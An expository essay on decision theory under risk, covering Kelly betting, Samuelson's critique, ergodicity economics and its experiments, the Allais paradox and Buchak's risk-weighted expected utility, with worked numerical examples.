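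Zhao offers the cautious rescuer another reason to gamble, even in a single case. Ross's result about long series of favourable bets suggests that all but extremely risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the option that saves more lives on average, if the policy covers enough independent decisions. Zhao argues that a person should adopt the plan she prefers for her whole life and follow it on each occasion, even when she would choose differently if that occasion stood alone. Zhao concedes that this argument doesn't apply if one decision has far higher stakes than the others or if she has few decisions left to make.

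The number of decisions required can be very large. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. If utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of people cured, always gambling is the better policy only if there are at least 5,060 such choices. With some exponential utility functions, it is never better.

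### Counting the same risk twice

If a person's utility function already reflects their caution, it is a mistake to subtract something more from expected utility for risk, such as an amount proportional to the variance.

Suppose a person with logarithmic utility has $20,000 and can toss a coin for another $20,000 or nothing. The expected gain is $10,000, but the toss is worth only about $8,284 to her. The difference of $1,716 is her risk premium. If she subtracts it again because the toss is risky, she will value the toss at about $6,570 and sell it for $7,000. She would then have $27,000 for certain, although keeping the toss had the same expected utility for her as having $28,284.

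The mistake is more obvious if she values a lottery at its expected utility minus the variance of its utility. A coin toss that gives her a utility of 1 or 5 has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, so she values it at −1. She would rather have a utility of 1 for certain, even though the toss can't give her less than that and might give her 5. The problem remains if she subtracts a smaller amount, k times the variance. She will then prefer the worse of two outcomes for certain to an even chance of either whenever their utilities differ by more than 2/k. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms rule out paying a premium merely to avoid uncertainty when it leaves a person worse off whatever happens.

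If the utility function leaves out some of the harms of risk, they need to be added. A person may lie awake before the result, or feel much worse about ending up with nothing because she gave up a sure gain. Those feelings are part of what happens to her, so she should include them in the outcomes and then take the average. If her utility function measures only how good each outcome is, and she dislikes risk for its own sake, she can subtract more for the risk without counting anything twice. But if her preferences then no longer fit the average of any utility function, she has to reject at least one of the axioms, most likely independence.

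## What repeated bets with a share of one's wealth show

Repeatedly betting all of one's wealth on a coin flip that either triples it or takes it all leaves nearly everyone who keeps betting with nothing, even though average wealth rises every round. Gains and losses can also compound when no single loss is total. For example, an investor who keeps her money in shares gains or loses a percentage of her current balance each year.

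Suppose a person starts with $100 and can bet on a fair coin as often as she likes. Her stake grows by 50 per cent if the coin lands heads and shrinks by 40 per cent if it lands tails.

### Why the average rises while most people lose

If she stakes everything in every round, she has $150 or $60 after one toss, an average of $105. After two tosses she has $225 a quarter of the time, $90 half the time and $36 otherwise, an average of $110.25, but three times in four she has less than she started with. A win and a loss, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If she wins as often as she loses, her wealth therefore shrinks by 10 per cent every two rounds, or about 5.1 per cent a round, while the average across all possible outcomes grows by 5 per cent a round.

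The median in the table is the middle result, the one a typical player gets.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 50 | $1,147 | $7.18 | 24% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

Both columns are correct because a few players end with very large sums. Someone who wins 65 of the 100 tosses ends with about $480,000. About one player in 570 wins at least that many tosses, and those players account for more than nine-tenths of the average. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) explain this bet the same way in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*.

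### Kelly's rule

She can do better by staking only part of her wealth each time. If she stakes a share f and keeps the rest in cash, a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by

(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

The term 0.1f is her average gain over the two rounds, and 0.2f² is how much the swings in her wealth reduce that gain. Like a risk premium, this reduction grows with the square of the stake. The expression peaks at 1.0125 when f is 0.25, which is growth of about 0.62 per cent a round. It falls back to 1 when f is 0.5, and at any higher stake her typical wealth shrinks.

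| Share staked | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of being ahead after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.63% | 0.47% | $159 | 82% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | $186 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | $100 | 46% |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $0.52 | 14% |

Kelly's rule is to stake the share of one's wealth that makes typical wealth grow fastest. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly of Bell Labs imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private but unreliable wire while he can still bet at the original odds. Betting everything each time would maximise his expected money, but he would be certain to go broke if he never stopped. Kelly found that at even odds the gambler should stake a share of his money equal to the chance that the wire is right minus the chance that it is wrong. If it is right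 60 per cent of the time, he should stake 20 per cent.

Kelly's derivation uses the law of large numbers. In a long series of our coin tosses, the proportion of heads almost certainly gets close to one half, so the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth gets close to

G = ½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f).

Kelly's rule is to choose the f that maximizes G. In an endless game, someone who follows this rule will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead.

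But G is also the expected change in log wealth from a single toss, so a person with logarithmic utility should stake 25 per cent too. Since n rounds raise her expected utility by nG, this is true whether she bets once or a thousand times. Kelly reached Bernoulli's formula because logarithms turn products into sums, to which the law of large numbers applies. He wrote that this reason had "nothing to do with the value function" of the gambler. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and could not reinvest his winnings, the results would add up without a logarithm, and Kelly thought he should then maximise his expected money.

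Kelly's gambler sometimes makes bets that lose money on average. Suppose horses A, B and C have a 50, 30 and 20 per cent chance of winning, and the track pays back $3 for each dollar bet on the winner if it is A or B, and $2.50 if it is C. A dollar on B returns 90 cents on average, but the gambler should put 10 per cent of his money on B, along with 30 per cent on A. The bet on B can pay off when A loses, so it works like insurance and lets him stake more on A than the 25 per cent he would risk on A alone.

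### Samuelson's objection

Kelly acknowledged that if the game ended after a fixed number of bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke. Samuelson took up this point in 1971, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*. He accepted that over a long series Kelly's rule makes it "virtually certain" that a person will end up richer than she would have with another strategy. But however long the series, the rule may not give her the highest expected utility because, as with his colleague's hundred bets, the chance of being ahead doesn't account for how much she stands to gain or lose.

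Suppose her utility is −1/x, where x is her wealth. She wants the average of 1/x to be as low as possible. Each round multiplies that average by

m = ½ × 1/(1 + 0.5f) + ½ × 1/(1 − 0.4f),

and n independent rounds multiply it by mⁿ. The stake that makes m smallest also makes mⁿ smallest, so the number of rounds has no effect on the best share. Calculus gives the condition

(1 + 0.5f)/(1 − 0.4f) = √1.25,

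so she should stake about 12.5 per cent. She gains nothing by changing the share as she goes along, since the best share for the last round is the same at every level of wealth, and the same is then true of the round before it.

If she staked 25 per cent instead, as Kelly's rule prescribes, m would be exactly 1, so a hundred rounds, or a million, would be no better for her than refusing to bet. Staking 12.5 per cent for a hundred rounds is as good for her as finishing with $136 for certain.

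A Kelly bettor facing the same tosses will still probably end up richer than she does. The chance is 62 per cent after 100 rounds, 80 per cent after 1,000 and 99.7 per cent after 10,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, finds that such near-certainty can take a very long time to reach when the bets are risky. If 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads, he has $1,733 and she has $488. If only 40 do, he has $20 and she has $52. These two results are equally likely, and on her utility function the extra $32 she has in the bad case matters far more than the $1,245 she misses in the good one.

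Someone with square-root utility should instead stake more than Kelly's rule recommends. Her best stake is 50 per cent, even though her typical wealth doesn't grow at that level, because the rare large fortunes add a good deal to her expected utility. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson granted that the log-maximiser would almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he saw no reason to change those tastes.

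In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's rule as a practical tool but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He illustrates the danger with a simulation in which an investor with $1,000 makes 700 bets, each returning an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. In 1,000 runs of Kelly's rule, the median result was $17,269 and one run in six ended above $100,000, but the worst left the investor with $18. Staking half as much lowered the median to $8,043, but raised the worst result to $145 and cut the share of runs that made no profit from 13 per cent to about 5 per cent. Many investors use this "half Kelly" compromise, which is close to the best strategy for someone whose utility is −1/x, where x is wealth.

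Samuelson's argument refutes the claim that long-run results require everyone to have logarithmic utility. But it assumes that expected utility is the right standard, which some more recent critics deny.

### Growth over time in place of utility

The physicist Ole Peters thinks growth rates should replace expected utility altogether. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he rejected averages over "parallel universes" because a person deciding whether to buy a ticket for a coin-toss lottery gets no benefit from how she might have fared if the coin had landed differently. He thinks she should care about how her wealth grows over time.

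He borrows a term from physics for the difference. A quantity is ergodic if its average over all its possible values equals its average over a long time. In the coin bet, the dollar change in wealth isn't ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that attending to this distinction resolves many puzzles of economic theory. He reads Bernoulli's expected logarithm as a growth rate that economists have mistaken for a measure of satisfaction, and writes in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* that it requires neither utility nor psychology.

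On this view, the right function to average depends on how wealth changes. It is linear when gains and losses add, and logarithmic when they multiply. Suppose a person with $10,000 can take a bet every year that gains her $5,000 or loses her $4,000 with equal probability. If the amounts stay the same each year, she gains $500 a year on average, and under the growth rule she should accept. If each bet instead raises her entire wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent, she should refuse. In either case, the first year leaves her with $15,000 or $6,000, so anyone who evaluates that year alone by the expected utility of wealth must make the same choice in both cases. Over many years the final results differ, so someone who maximises expected utility may also choose differently in the two cases.

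Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, derives the growth rule from axioms much like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, plus one that requires a person to rank two ways in which her wealth might develop by their long-run growth. Under this added axiom, the process that governs her wealth determines her utility function, so she is not free to have her own. Lawson concedes that the axiom concerns an infinite future, which nobody has. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to games between several players.

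Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms show that the theory does not require bets to be repeated. This answers the charge that economists have confused two kinds of average, but it leaves open whether growth in wealth is a good aim.

To show that it can be a bad one, Doctor and colleagues describe a person with $10,000 who must choose between two processes lasting three rounds:

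- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves her with a tiny fraction of a cent.
- Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000.

B gives her a 99.97 per cent chance of $10 million. But its rare disaster is so extreme that the base-10 logarithm of her wealth falls by an average of about 19 per round, compared with 3 under A. She should therefore choose A under the growth rule, which nearly everyone would consider absurd.

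The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which also ranks A above B. But someone who accepts expected utility can choose a function that doesn't fall without limit as wealth approaches zero, while someone who follows the growth rule has no choice of function once the process is given. Peters could fairly answer that B would be ruinous in an endless series, since a disaster happens about once in 10,000 rounds, but that answer doesn't help someone who faces only three rounds.

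People also spend money before the end of their lives. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, describes an investor who earns, spends and saves in youth, middle age and retirement. Economists can calculate how much she should spend at each stage if they know her preferences, but Toda doubts that growth maximisation provides any answer. He also calls the programme pseudoscience because, he argues, it makes few testable predictions. This seems too strong, because he derives one himself. Suppose shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Under the growth rule, every investor who cares only about final wealth should hold 100 per cent shares, whereas under expected utility someone with relative risk aversion of 2 should hold 50 per cent.

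The two camps still disagree about how much of ergodicity economics is new. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) call it traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and think any general theory of risky choice needs psychology. In a published reply, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) point to laboratory results that they think expected utility can't explain.

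### Experiments in which gains add or multiply

If people follow the growth rule, their relative risk aversion should be 0 when gains add to wealth and 1 when they multiply it. If instead each person has one fixed utility function with constant relative risk aversion, their risk aversion should be the same in both settings, though it may differ from person to person.

Meder and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen with 18 people, who lay in a brain scanner on two days. Each day they received 1,000 kroner (about $155) and learned, by watching, how nine abstract images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, up to 428 kroner. On the other day each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the pair they chose had an equal chance of being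 applied to their wealth. At the end of the day, the experimenters carried out ten of the chosen gambles, picked at random. The choices fitted a nearly linear utility function on the adding day and a nearly logarithmic one on the multiplying day.

Doctor and colleagues object that this analysis treats each choice as if it were the only one. The participants received only a final sum, so expected utility should apply to that sum, which could be distributed quite differently on the two days. The experimenters had also limited how high or low wealth could go. Multiplied gains are also harder to work out, which might have made participants who dislike unclear odds more cautious.

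In a later experiment, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), people were more cautious with multiplied gains only when they had to decide quickly.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, answered some of the criticisms with a larger, preregistered experiment. Their 58 participants could see their wealth throughout, and each of the 160 choices per session changed it immediately. Their pay was proportional to the final total and averaged about $75.

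| Session | Growth rule's prediction | Estimated relative risk aversion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add | 0 | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.27 |
| Gains multiply | 1 | 1.06 | 0.66 to 1.46 |

All 58 people were more cautious when gains multiplied. Those who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

These results are strong evidence against a fixed utility function applied to the points on the screen, the version of expected utility that Skjold and colleagues tested. They are weaker evidence about the expected utility of total wealth. With about $75 at stake, a person who cared only about total wealth should have been almost risk-neutral in both sessions, unless the limits on pay and in-game wealth gave her a reason for caution. The participants were probably judging the game in isolation, as people do with other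 small bets.

The results also don't prove that anyone was trying to maximise growth. The nine images were spaced roughly evenly in points in one session and roughly evenly in ratios in the other. Someone who simply ranked them from worst to best, and chose the pair with the better average rank, would appear to have nearly linear utility in the first case and nearly logarithmic utility in the second. Skjold and colleagues rule out some simple habits, such as repeating a choice that has just paid off, but they don't rule out ranking the images.

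Software can also lose money by maximising the average in the wrong setting. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a standard learning algorithm trained on a version of the 50 per cent up, 40 per cent down bet. It learned to avoid the worst strategy, always staking everything, but still ended with less than it started with.

### Betting on a biased coin

People do much worse when they have to work out the right stake themselves. Elm Wealth's *Lessons from Betting on a Biased Coin* (2016) describes an experiment with 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals. Each received $25 and had half an hour, enough time for about 300 tosses, to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side and would keep their final balance,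 up to a maximum. They learned that the maximum was $250 only when a winning bet would take them to it.

Kelly's rule is to stake 20 per cent of one's money on heads every time. In simulations, staking a constant share of between 10 and 20 per cent gave about a 95 per cent chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21 per cent of the players reached it, and 28 per cent went bust, finishing with less than $2. Eighteen people staked everything on a single toss. Others raised their stakes after losing, to try to win the money back. Five had heard of Kelly's rule, but it made little difference for two of them.

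The average stake was 15 per cent of a player's balance, which Skjold and colleagues describe as relatively close to the growth-maximising share. But players bet erratically, and alternating between tiny and huge stakes can ruin a player even if their average stake is sensible.

Kelly's rule was not exactly the right standard because the payout was capped at $250. Players gained nothing from money above that amount, so they had reason to stake less as they approached it. Samuelson had noted that when utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the best strategy usually involves more risk than Kelly's rule at low wealth and less at high wealth. But no concave utility function can justify betting on tails, which 41 of the 61 players did at least once, because each dollar staked on tails lost 20 cents on average and added risk.

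## Whether it can be rational to dislike risk in utility itself

Someone who maximises expected utility can be cautious about money only if her utility function is concave. The theory ranks gambles by their average utility, so two gambles with the same average are equally good however widely their utilities are spread. Some philosophers and economists think a rational person may also care about that spread. Whether this makes sense depends on what "utility" means.

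### Two meanings of utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who love coffee. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but will give up a guaranteed cup only for the chance of a very large gain. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none.

If utility measures how much good an outcome does a person, only the first drinker has diminishing marginal utility. The claim that risk aversion is diminishing marginal utility is then substantive, and the second drinker is a counterexample. Anyone defending the claim has to argue that this drinker is making a mistake, or that she enjoys the second cup less than she thinks.

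Many economists use "utility" differently, to mean whatever numbers represent a person's choices among gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Both drinkers turn down the even chance of two cups, so two cups must have less than twice the utility of one for each of them (counting no coffee as zero). In this sense of utility, risk aversion implies concave utility almost by definition, so the concavity describes the drinkers' caution but cannot explain it.

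If "utility" is used in the economists' sense, nobody who satisfies the axioms can dislike risk in utility, because her utilities already reflect all her caution. The rest of this dispute is about utility as a measure of good, which is closer to what Bernoulli meant.

### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make but no utility function over money can represent. Schwarz gives a version with small sums in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Someone draws a ball from an urn containing 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue.

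| Option | Red (80) | Green (19) | Blue (1) | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £200 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 | £228 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 | £1,028 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. In the first choice they will probably win nothing anyway, so they go for the larger prize. In the second they can have £1,000 for certain, and they don't want to risk it for another £200.

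Replacing A with B changes expected utility by

0.19 × [u(1,200) − u(1,000)] − 0.01 × [u(1,000) − u(0)].

Replacing C with D changes expected utility by the same amount as replacing A with B, because C differs from A, and D from B, only in what a red ball pays, and that payment is the same within each pair. The person should choose B and D if the change is positive, and A and C if it is negative. No utility curve can make the change positive in one choice and negative in the other. The common preferences therefore violate the independence axiom.

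Allais used much larger prizes. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. But they also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

### Buchak's rule

Lara Buchak thinks such preferences can be rational. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, lets a person give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes beyond their probability. Let the possible utilities be u₁, u₂, …, uₙ from worst to best, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. The value of the gamble is

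u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The person starts with the worst outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds each possible improvement on it. The risk function r sets the weight of each improvement according to the probability of getting it. The value of r never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, improvements that she is unlikely to get have less weight than their probability. The economist John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982 as a description of behaviour, and Buchak defends it as a standard of rational choice.

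Suppose a person has linear utility and r(p) = p². Her value for D is

0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.19² × 200 = 980.1 + 7.2 = 987.3.

The same method gives A a value of 40 to her, B a value of 43.3 and C a value of 1,000. She therefore prefers B to A and C to D, as Allais's subjects do.

The blue ball has one chance in a hundred of being drawn in both choices, but its weight differs. In D it brings the worst outcome, which has a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 2 per cent. In A it only raises her chance of winning £1,000 from 19 to 20 per cent, so its weight is 0.20² − 0.19², or about 0.4 per cent. Giving up the £1,000 on blue therefore lowers a gamble's value to her by 19.9 in the second choice and 3.9 in the first, while the extra £200 on green raises it by 7.2 in both.

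Buchak (2014), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, states that the risk function allows Allais's own choices only if r(0.11) − r(0.10) is smaller than 1 − r(0.99). The squared rule easily meets this condition, since 0.0021 is less than 0.0199. But it produces the choices only if $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as $1 million, so the person's utility function must also be somewhat concave over sums this large.

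### What the rule permits

Under Buchak's rule, the first coffee drinker can have concave utility while the second has linear utility and a convex risk function. A person may also have both concave utility and a convex risk function.

The squared rule values a gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries. If p is the chance that one try gives at least some amount, p² is the chance that both do. An even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 25 instead of 50, because the worse of two tries is 100 only a quarter of the time.

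With linear utility and safe wealth, someone who follows this rule accepts an even chance of winning or losing only if the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss, whatever the stake. She refuses to risk $100 to win $110 whether she is rich or poor, but she will risk $1,000 to win $3,001. Rabin's theorem showed that concave utility cannot sensibly produce this combination. Arrow's result also fails for her, because if she starts with safe wealth, she should refuse some favourable bets at any stake, however small.

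This freedom can make her prefer not to have information that might help her choose. Suppose she can choose between C and D after someone tells her whether the ball is red. If it is red, C and D pay the same. If it isn't, D gives her a 95 per cent chance of £1,200, which is worth 0.95² × 1,200 = £1,083 to her, so she will take D. Being told the colour therefore leaves her with D's overall prospects, which she values beforehand at £987. If she isn't told, she can take C, so she would pay up to £12 not to know the colour. This is the same violation of event-wise dominance that allowed Samuelson's colleague to want a hundred bets but not one.

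Williamson and Bottomley (2024) raise a further objection in *Rational risk‐aversion*. They think that a person who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. The squared rule breaks this principle. Under the rule, a sure £25 and an even chance of £100 or nothing are both worth £25. If a coin toss decides which of them the person receives, she has a quarter chance of £100, a half chance of £25 and a quarter chance of nothing. That is worth only £18.75, so she would pay up to £6.25 to avoid the toss.

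Williamson and Bottomley also reject ordinary expected utility, which they consider too restrictive. They favour a rule called weighted-linear utility, in which an outcome's extra weight depends on how good the outcome is, not on its rank within the gamble. This rule satisfies the principle about indifference and lets people treat risk differently when millions are at stake than when only loose change is.

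Buchak requires only that improving any possible outcome always make a gamble better. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that this is compatible with much more extreme caution. He lets the worst outcome have infinite weight, so a gamble with a better worst outcome always wins, and the other outcomes matter only when the worst outcomes are equal. One of his functions replaces p² with −log(1 − p). In the urn, C then beats D however large the prize on green. A and B have the same worst outcome, and B wins by 253 to 223. So someone who would never give up a guaranteed sum for a gamble that might pay less can also have Allais's pattern of preferences.

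### Putting the risk into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility often reply that Allais's table leaves out regret. If someone chooses D and draws the blue ball, she gets nothing when she could have had £1,000 for certain, and she may bitterly regret her choice. If she chooses B and draws the blue ball, she also gets nothing, but she was likely to win nothing anyway. Because the two outcomes differ, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears.

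With linear utility, the regret would have to be as bad as losing more than £2,800 to justify choosing C, because D is better by £28 on average and the blue ball comes up one time in a hundred. Concave utility would lower the figure. Some people may feel the regret this strongly, but a person who would not pay anything like £2,800 to escape it can't use it to justify choosing C.

Regret also cannot explain every case. Schwarz imagines someone near the end of life whose children will receive the money after a secret draw. Nobody will feel regret, since the person will have died and the draw is secret, yet the person may still prefer B to A and C to D. Schwarz's answer is to include the risk itself in the outcome, so that choosing D and drawing the blue ball leads to "£0 and incurred avoidable risk". If the person cares whether her choices are risky, a full description of what happens should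 include that risk.

Schwarz accepts that this makes the theory, taken alone, compatible with any behaviour, since we can always suppose that the person has a basic desire to behave in just that way. But he points out that scientific theories usually make predictions only in combination with other assumptions, and we often have good evidence about what people want. For instance, players in a world chess championship want to win, and expected utility theory combined with that assumption rules out a great many moves.

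The more serious problem is with the argument for the theory. Schwarz takes an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright, because tossing is fairer. The theory can fit her preferences only if the description of each outcome includes how the child got the treat. But under von Neumann's method of measuring utility, she would then have to consider a lottery whose prizes include "Abbie gets the treat without any lottery", which is impossible to win. If outcomes can include facts about the gamble that produced them, many of the lotteries in the axioms are impossible, and the theorem no longer shows that she must maximise the average of anything.

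Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. His method, as Buchak explains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, treats winning £1,000 in C and winning £1,000 in D as different outcomes. The new utility of an outcome is its old utility multiplied by its weight under Buchak's rule and divided by its probability. The probability-weighted average of the new utilities then equals the total from her formula.

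In D, the squared rule gives winning £1,000 a new utility of 1,180 and winning £1,200 a new utility of 228. The average is 0.8 × 1,180 + 0.19 × 228 = 987.3, as before, but the larger prize now has a much lower utility than the smaller one. The order also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. If we start by giving £1,000 a utility of zero, which changes none of the person's choices, the new utilities are 0 for winning £1,000 and 38 for winning £1,200, so the larger prize has the higher utility.

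Buchak makes this objection with an example of her own and concludes that Pettigrew's utility is "a muddle" of two attitudes, how much a person values an outcome and how she treats risk. Her criticism seems fair if utility is supposed to measure how good outcomes are. If utility only has to represent choices, mixing the two attitudes matters less, but then Pettigrew and Buchak permit the same choices and disagree mainly about how to represent them.

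Another of Pettigrew's arguments does not depend on redescription. Suppose a bet on heads gives a person 100 units of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting gives 50. Expected utility values all three options at 50, while the squared rule values each bet at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other nothing, so the squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for the squared rule. Expected utility therefore gives more accurate estimates.

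Buchak replies that this doesn't mean anyone will choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. The argument also assumes that the value a person puts on a gamble is an estimate of what it will pay. A cautious person can agree that 50 is the best estimate of the bet's payoff and still rank the bet below a sure 30. Easwaran likewise thinks that treating expected utility as an estimate is a convenience, and that the essential purpose of a decision rule is to compare gambles.

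### Whether a long life removes the difference

Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet to win $200 or lose $100 but offered to take a hundred such bets. Someone with linear utility who follows the squared rule would make the same choices.

| Number of bets | Value of the whole series | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $236 | $23.57 |
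| 100 | $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 1,000 | $47,324 | $47.32 |

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, turns this apparent success for Buchak's rule into an objection. (Thoma values the hundred bets at $4,004.56, slightly less than the formula gives.) As the number of bets rises, the value of each approaches its expected payoff of $50. People make small risky choices all their lives, such as whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train, or whether to try a restaurant that may be excellent or awful. If a person considers all these choices together, picks the best plan for the whole series and sticks to it, she will treat each small risk almost exactly as expected utility theory recommends.

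The same thing happens if she takes account of the risks she already bears. Suppose her wealth at the end of the year is normally distributed with a standard deviation of £1,000. With linear utility and the squared rule, D is then worth about £23 more to her than C, although C was worth more when she considered the urn alone. The small-stakes version of Allais's choices, which seemed rational under the rule, is therefore no longer rational for her.

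She could avoid this by judging each choice separately, or by not committing to a plan. But Thoma argues that if she is free to do so, the rule gives her little guidance. With utilities like those in Samuelson's bet, she should cycle if she plans two journeys at a time and take the train if she plans three. The risk function was supposed to describe how prudent or adventurous a person is, which is a steady trait. Yet a very prudent person thinking of her whole life could accept a bet that a bolder person thinking only of today would refuse.

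Wilkinson accepts part of this. He proves that, for any continuous risk function, someone who follows Buchak's rule will choose the option with the higher expected value if the choice is repeated enough times. But we can't tell from the theorem how many repetitions are enough, and a person makes only so many decisions in a lifetime.

Wilkinson compares one certain cure for blindness with a 1 per cent chance of 101 cures, and reports that under the squared rule eleven repetitions are enough to make gambling the better policy. This appears to be a mistake. The chance of at least one success in eleven gambles is 10.5 per cent, and its square is about 1.1 per cent. The gambles are therefore worth about 1.1 certain cures, while the safe choice gives eleven. Under the formula, it takes roughly 320,000 repetitions for gambling to be better. The correction helps Wilkinson's case, because no donor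 will face this choice that often. Even a moderately cautious person may therefore keep choosing the certain cure.

Wilkinson gives other exceptions. If two options have exactly the same expected value, a person with a convex risk function keeps preferring the safer one however often she repeats the choice. People who do not bind themselves to a plan also have reason to become more cautious near the end of their lives, when few decisions remain to balance a loss. Most importantly, some decisions are far larger than all the others. A political leader deciding whether to start a war cannot rely on a lifetime of everyday choices to even out the result. Wilkinson thinks it would be strange to dismiss a theory for agreeing with its rival about everyday choices when the two disagree about the most important ones.

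Suppose a person is offered a bet with an even chance of losing some amount or gaining twice that amount, and her other risks are normally distributed and independent of the bet. If her utility is linear and she follows the squared rule, she should accept once the standard deviation of those other risks reaches about nine-tenths of the possible loss. Nearly everyone who owns shares or might lose a job meets this condition when the possible loss is $100, but few people do when it is $100,000.

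So Thoma's argument works well against using Buchak's rule to defend caution over small sums, which was a large part of the rule's appeal. It does not show that the rule is redundant when someone is deciding whether to risk most of what she has.

### Risk in moral choices

Risk aversion is hardest to explain by concave utility when the outcomes are benefits to other people. Curing the hundredth patient does as much good as curing the first, even though money may matter less to a donor as she gets richer. Zhao describes a game show contestant who has won $50,000 for charity. She has a 10 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that would raise this to $1 million, but she will lose everything if she is wrong. Every $5 buys a mosquito net, and each net does as much good as the last. Trying the question would raise $100,000 on average, yet many people would think it acceptable for her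 to stop.

Zhao argues that she should usually try. One argument, which we have already seen, is that she should follow the best plan for her whole life. But few people appear on a game show more than once, so Zhao adds a version that considers everyone's decisions together. In this version, a person should follow the rule she would most want everyone to follow in such situations.

Under the squared rule, a contestant who considers the gamble on its own values it at only $10,000. But if eleven contestants face the same choice independently and all play for the same charity, she should want all eleven to gamble. If she then plays safe herself, she is making an exception of her own case without a reason, and Zhao thinks this fails to treat other people as equals.

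This depends on the benefits adding up across people. The charity benefits equally whichever contestant wins, so one contestant's success can make up for another's failure. But someone risking her own savings can't pay her rent with a stranger's winnings. Zhao's rule gives her no reason to gamble unless she and the others agree to share the results, as the hundred people with small shares in Samuelson's bets did.

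Like the version for a single life, this argument assumes that the gambles are independent and that no decision outweighs all the rest, so Zhao's conclusion applies only to most moral decisions, not all. He notes that it does not require moderate risk aversion to be irrational, since even moderately risk-averse people should want everyone to maximise expected moral value when there are enough decisions. The argument does not apply to a unique choice between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million.

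### One large bet or several small ones

The earlier coin toss either triples a stake or loses it. Someone with linear utility who maximises expected utility should stake everything she owns. If she instead follows the squared rule, staking £1 is worth only 0.5² × £3 = 75p to her, so she should refuse, even though money doesn't matter less to her as she gets richer.

Disliking risk for its own sake gives her weaker protection than logarithmic utility would, though. If the coin returned five times the stake, the bet would be worth £1.25 to her for each pound staked, and she should again stake everything. A person with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would refuse to stake everything at any payout, because logarithmic utility treats having nothing as infinitely bad.

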